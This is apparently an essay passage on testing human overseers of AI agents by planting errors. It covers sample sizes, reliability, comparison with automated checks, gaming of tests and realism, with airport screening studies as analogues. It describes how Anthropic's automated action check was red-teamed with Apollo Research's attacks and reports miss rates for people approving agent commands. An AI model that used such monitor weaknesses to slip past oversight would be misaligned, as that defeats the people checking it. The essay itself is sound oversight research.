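A catch rate from a handful of errors is mostly luck. If a tester wants to estimate a catch rate *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95 per cent confidence, the number of planted errors needed is roughly:

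*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *m*²

For a catch rate near 50 per cent and a margin of 10 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or about 96 errors. Halving the margin to 5 points takes four times as many, about 384. The hotel clerk's 3 out of 50 is a small sample but still informative, because every plausible true rate, from 2 to 16 per cent, is bad.

A perfect score on a small test doesn't show that a clerk rarely misses errors. Suppose a clerk catches all 30 planted errors. A clerk with a true miss rate of 9.5 per cent would still have about a 5 per cent chance of doing this (0.905³⁰), so the result can't rule out a miss rate of almost 10 per cent. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible miss rate after *n* errors without a miss is 3 ÷ *n*. To support a claim that the clerk misses fewer than 1 in 100, a company would need the clerk to catch about 300 planted errors without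 a miss.

These numbers apply to each kind of error separately. They also assume that the results are independent, which isn't quite true if the same few clerks see all the errors. At the furniture maker, planting errors in 3 per cent of requests would produce about two a day, so collecting 96 of one kind would take more than ten weeks. The busier hotel clerk, who probably needs testing more, would see 12 a day and reach 96 in eight days.

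Judging an individual is a different problem from judging an arrangement, because the scores have to separate good overseers from lucky ones. Psychologists call the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people the reliability of a test. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, so roughly 30 per cent of the variation was still chance, such as one screener happening to get harder images. A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, gives the reliability of a test that is *k* times as long:

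new reliability = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With *r* at 0.7, four times as many threats would raise the reliability to 2.8 ÷ 3.1, or about 0.9. Reliability matters for fairness to staff because EU rules require screeners with low scores to retrain. Buser and colleagues advise a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences. In the last six months of their data, more than 80 per cent of screeners hadn't seen enough projected threats for their scores to be that reliable.

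A company also has to measure false stops, which many airport systems can't do. The airport recorded how often screeners rejected a bag without a projected threat, but many of those bags contained a real problem, such as a bottle of liquid over the limit. With agents, a tester could ask experts to review a sample of the refused requests without telling them whether the clerk had refused or approved each one.

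### Compared with what?

Even an accurate catch rate doesn't show how much an overseer adds to other checks. Suppose a company plants 100 payments to false accounts in a copy of its payment system, and the clerk reviewing them catches 40. The company then runs the same 100 payments without the clerk, and the bank's check of names against account numbers stops 60. The bank would have stopped 36 of the clerk's 40 anyway, so for this kind of fraud the clerk raises the total only from 60 to 64.

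The company should then try an automated check. A few lines of ordinary code that compare each account number with the one on file might stop 95 of the 100. If adding the clerk raises that to 96, the clerk's time would be better spent on errors the code can't recognise, such as an invoice for work the supplier never did. A fair comparison must also count false stops under each arrangement.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish an overseer's ability to detect errors from a more demanding standard they call synergy, where the person and the system together do better than either alone. Showing synergy requires testing the person alone, the system alone, and the two together.

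In Anthropic's experiment, the testers added almost nothing to the automated check, but they had to judge every command. A company could instead ask people about only the doubtful ones. Anthropic does something like this in Claude Code, where the agent may ask the user for permission after the automated check blocks an action. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it goes back to manual approvals. Planted errors could test whether people judge those few requests better.

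### Would companies game the tests?

A company that needs a high catch rate has a reason to make the test easy. It can plant obvious errors, test its best clerk or warn everyone that it is test week. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, which gives screeners a reason to look for signs of a projected image instead of signs of a weapon.

Scores can also rise without anyone cheating. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, catch rates rose over the four years. The screeners may have improved, or they may have come to recognise the stored images, and the data can't show which. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images once the average catch rate approaches 90 per cent.

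A better protection is to let outsiders choose the errors and keep them secret. Anthropic did this for its automated check with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo shared a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the check against them. Apollo then tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened check caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the earlier version had caught. A regulator could require the same kind of test for human overseers.

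Companies can also game labels, and more easily than catch rates. If a company adds an "approve all" button, the hotel clerk still counts as "in the loop" even if the clerk stops checking each decision. A false catch rate is a specific claim, so an outside tester could disprove it.

### Do people behave normally in a test?

People who know what a test is about are likely to do better than they would at work. In a browser game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players who had been warned about threats missed a third of them over 40,000 plays. Anthropic's testers, who were not warned, missed 86 per cent. The players, the commands and the stakes all differed, so the warning can't account for the whole gap, but a company that announced its tests would probably get a miss rate closer to the game's.

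Airports reduce this problem by testing screeners continuously. Screeners know that the software is always monitoring them and that any bag might contain a projected threat, so they have no separate test period in which to behave differently. A company could likewise tell its clerks that it plants errors all year, without telling them when. This also seems fairer than testing people in secret.

Constant testing can make people more likely to miss real threats. If every alarming request a clerk has seen was a test, the clerk may mistake a real fraud for another test. Revealing whether a request was a test only after the clerk has decided removes most of the temptation to guess. Buser and colleagues describe a related problem, where screeners who see threats only as projections may assume that a bag is safe once the software reports that nothing was projected. Buser and colleagues recommend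 frequent covert tests with real objects, so that screeners continue to expect real threats.

### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Projected threat images often don't look realistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images from their own airport and judged that 34 per cent had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene. In some, a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and in others a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it.

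The flaws seem to matter little. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed the same 600 images to 83 other screeners, with and without the projected threat. Threats at an odd angle to everything else in the bag were easier to find, but threats that seemed to pass through other objects were not. They estimated that without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8 per cent instead of 11.7. This difference is too small to worry an airport much, but the estimate covers only visible flaws, not implausible hiding places.

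Errors by AI agents may be harder to imitate than a gun in a suitcase. If an agent has spent an hour updating a website, a planted request to wipe a disk stands out in a way that a real mistake might not. Testers could instead copy errors from past incidents and place them in the same kind of task. They would have to update the collection with each new model, since a newer agent may make different mistakes. Testers can't plant a kind of error that nobody has thought of, so a profile should list the kinds that the company tested and mark all others as untested.

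Some errors have no agreed answer to test against. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that no decision can satisfy together. A bank could plant pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and check whether its reviewers notice when the outcomes differ. A bank that passed this test could still be unfair in other ways.

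### The case for keeping simple labels

A label is quick to check. An auditor can find out in an afternoon whether a payment can leave without a clerk's approval by trying to send one. Measuring the catch rates for a single arrangement could take months and needs someone who knows how to run experiments on people. Langer and colleagues place methods of checking compliance on a scale from checklists to experiments. The checklists cover items such as whether a stop button exists and whether the overseer has had training. The experiments measure whether overseers detect and correct errors.

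Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for instance by adding an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough answer. They don't think experiments can simply replace checklists, because results from one workplace may not hold in another, and it isn't clear how often a company should repeat a test, for example after a software update or a change of staff. Small businesses may be unable to afford the expertise, and some may avoid AI if they can't tell whether they comply with the law. Without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could also count as compliant, and a company could justify whatever it had done as the best option available.

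The possible harm seems a better basis than an unclear checklist for deciding how much to document and test, because the hotel group would pass most checklists. An agent that drafts replies to customers, which staff can edit before sending, may need only a label and a note of who is responsible. An agent that can pay out large sums or change patients' prescriptions should have measured catch rates. For agents between these two, a company could fill in the entries that take almost no effort, such as the workload, the source of the information and what happens if nobody responds. At the hotel group, those entries alone would have shown that the clerk had 36 seconds for a check that takes 150.

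Before running the test, the company should write down what results it would accept. If it decides in advance that clerks must stop at least 70 per cent of payments to false accounts, it can't later describe 6 per cent as reasonable in the circumstances. The company can't determine that threshold by experiment, because it depends on a judgment about how much loss is tolerable.

The human's position in the loop still belongs at the top of the profile because several other entries depend on it. It determines whether an action stops or goes ahead when the person doesn't respond, and whether the time margin depends on how many requests arrive or on how quickly an action becomes final. A rule that certain irreversible actions must wait for a person is also simple enough for software to enforce without exception.

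The label is most useful when it names the decision it covers. "Human in the loop" could describe either company's whole payment process. One sentence can be more specific: "A clerk must approve each payment, and nobody checks which invoices the agent leaves out." A supplier who hasn't been paid would then know to check whether the agent left out their invoice.
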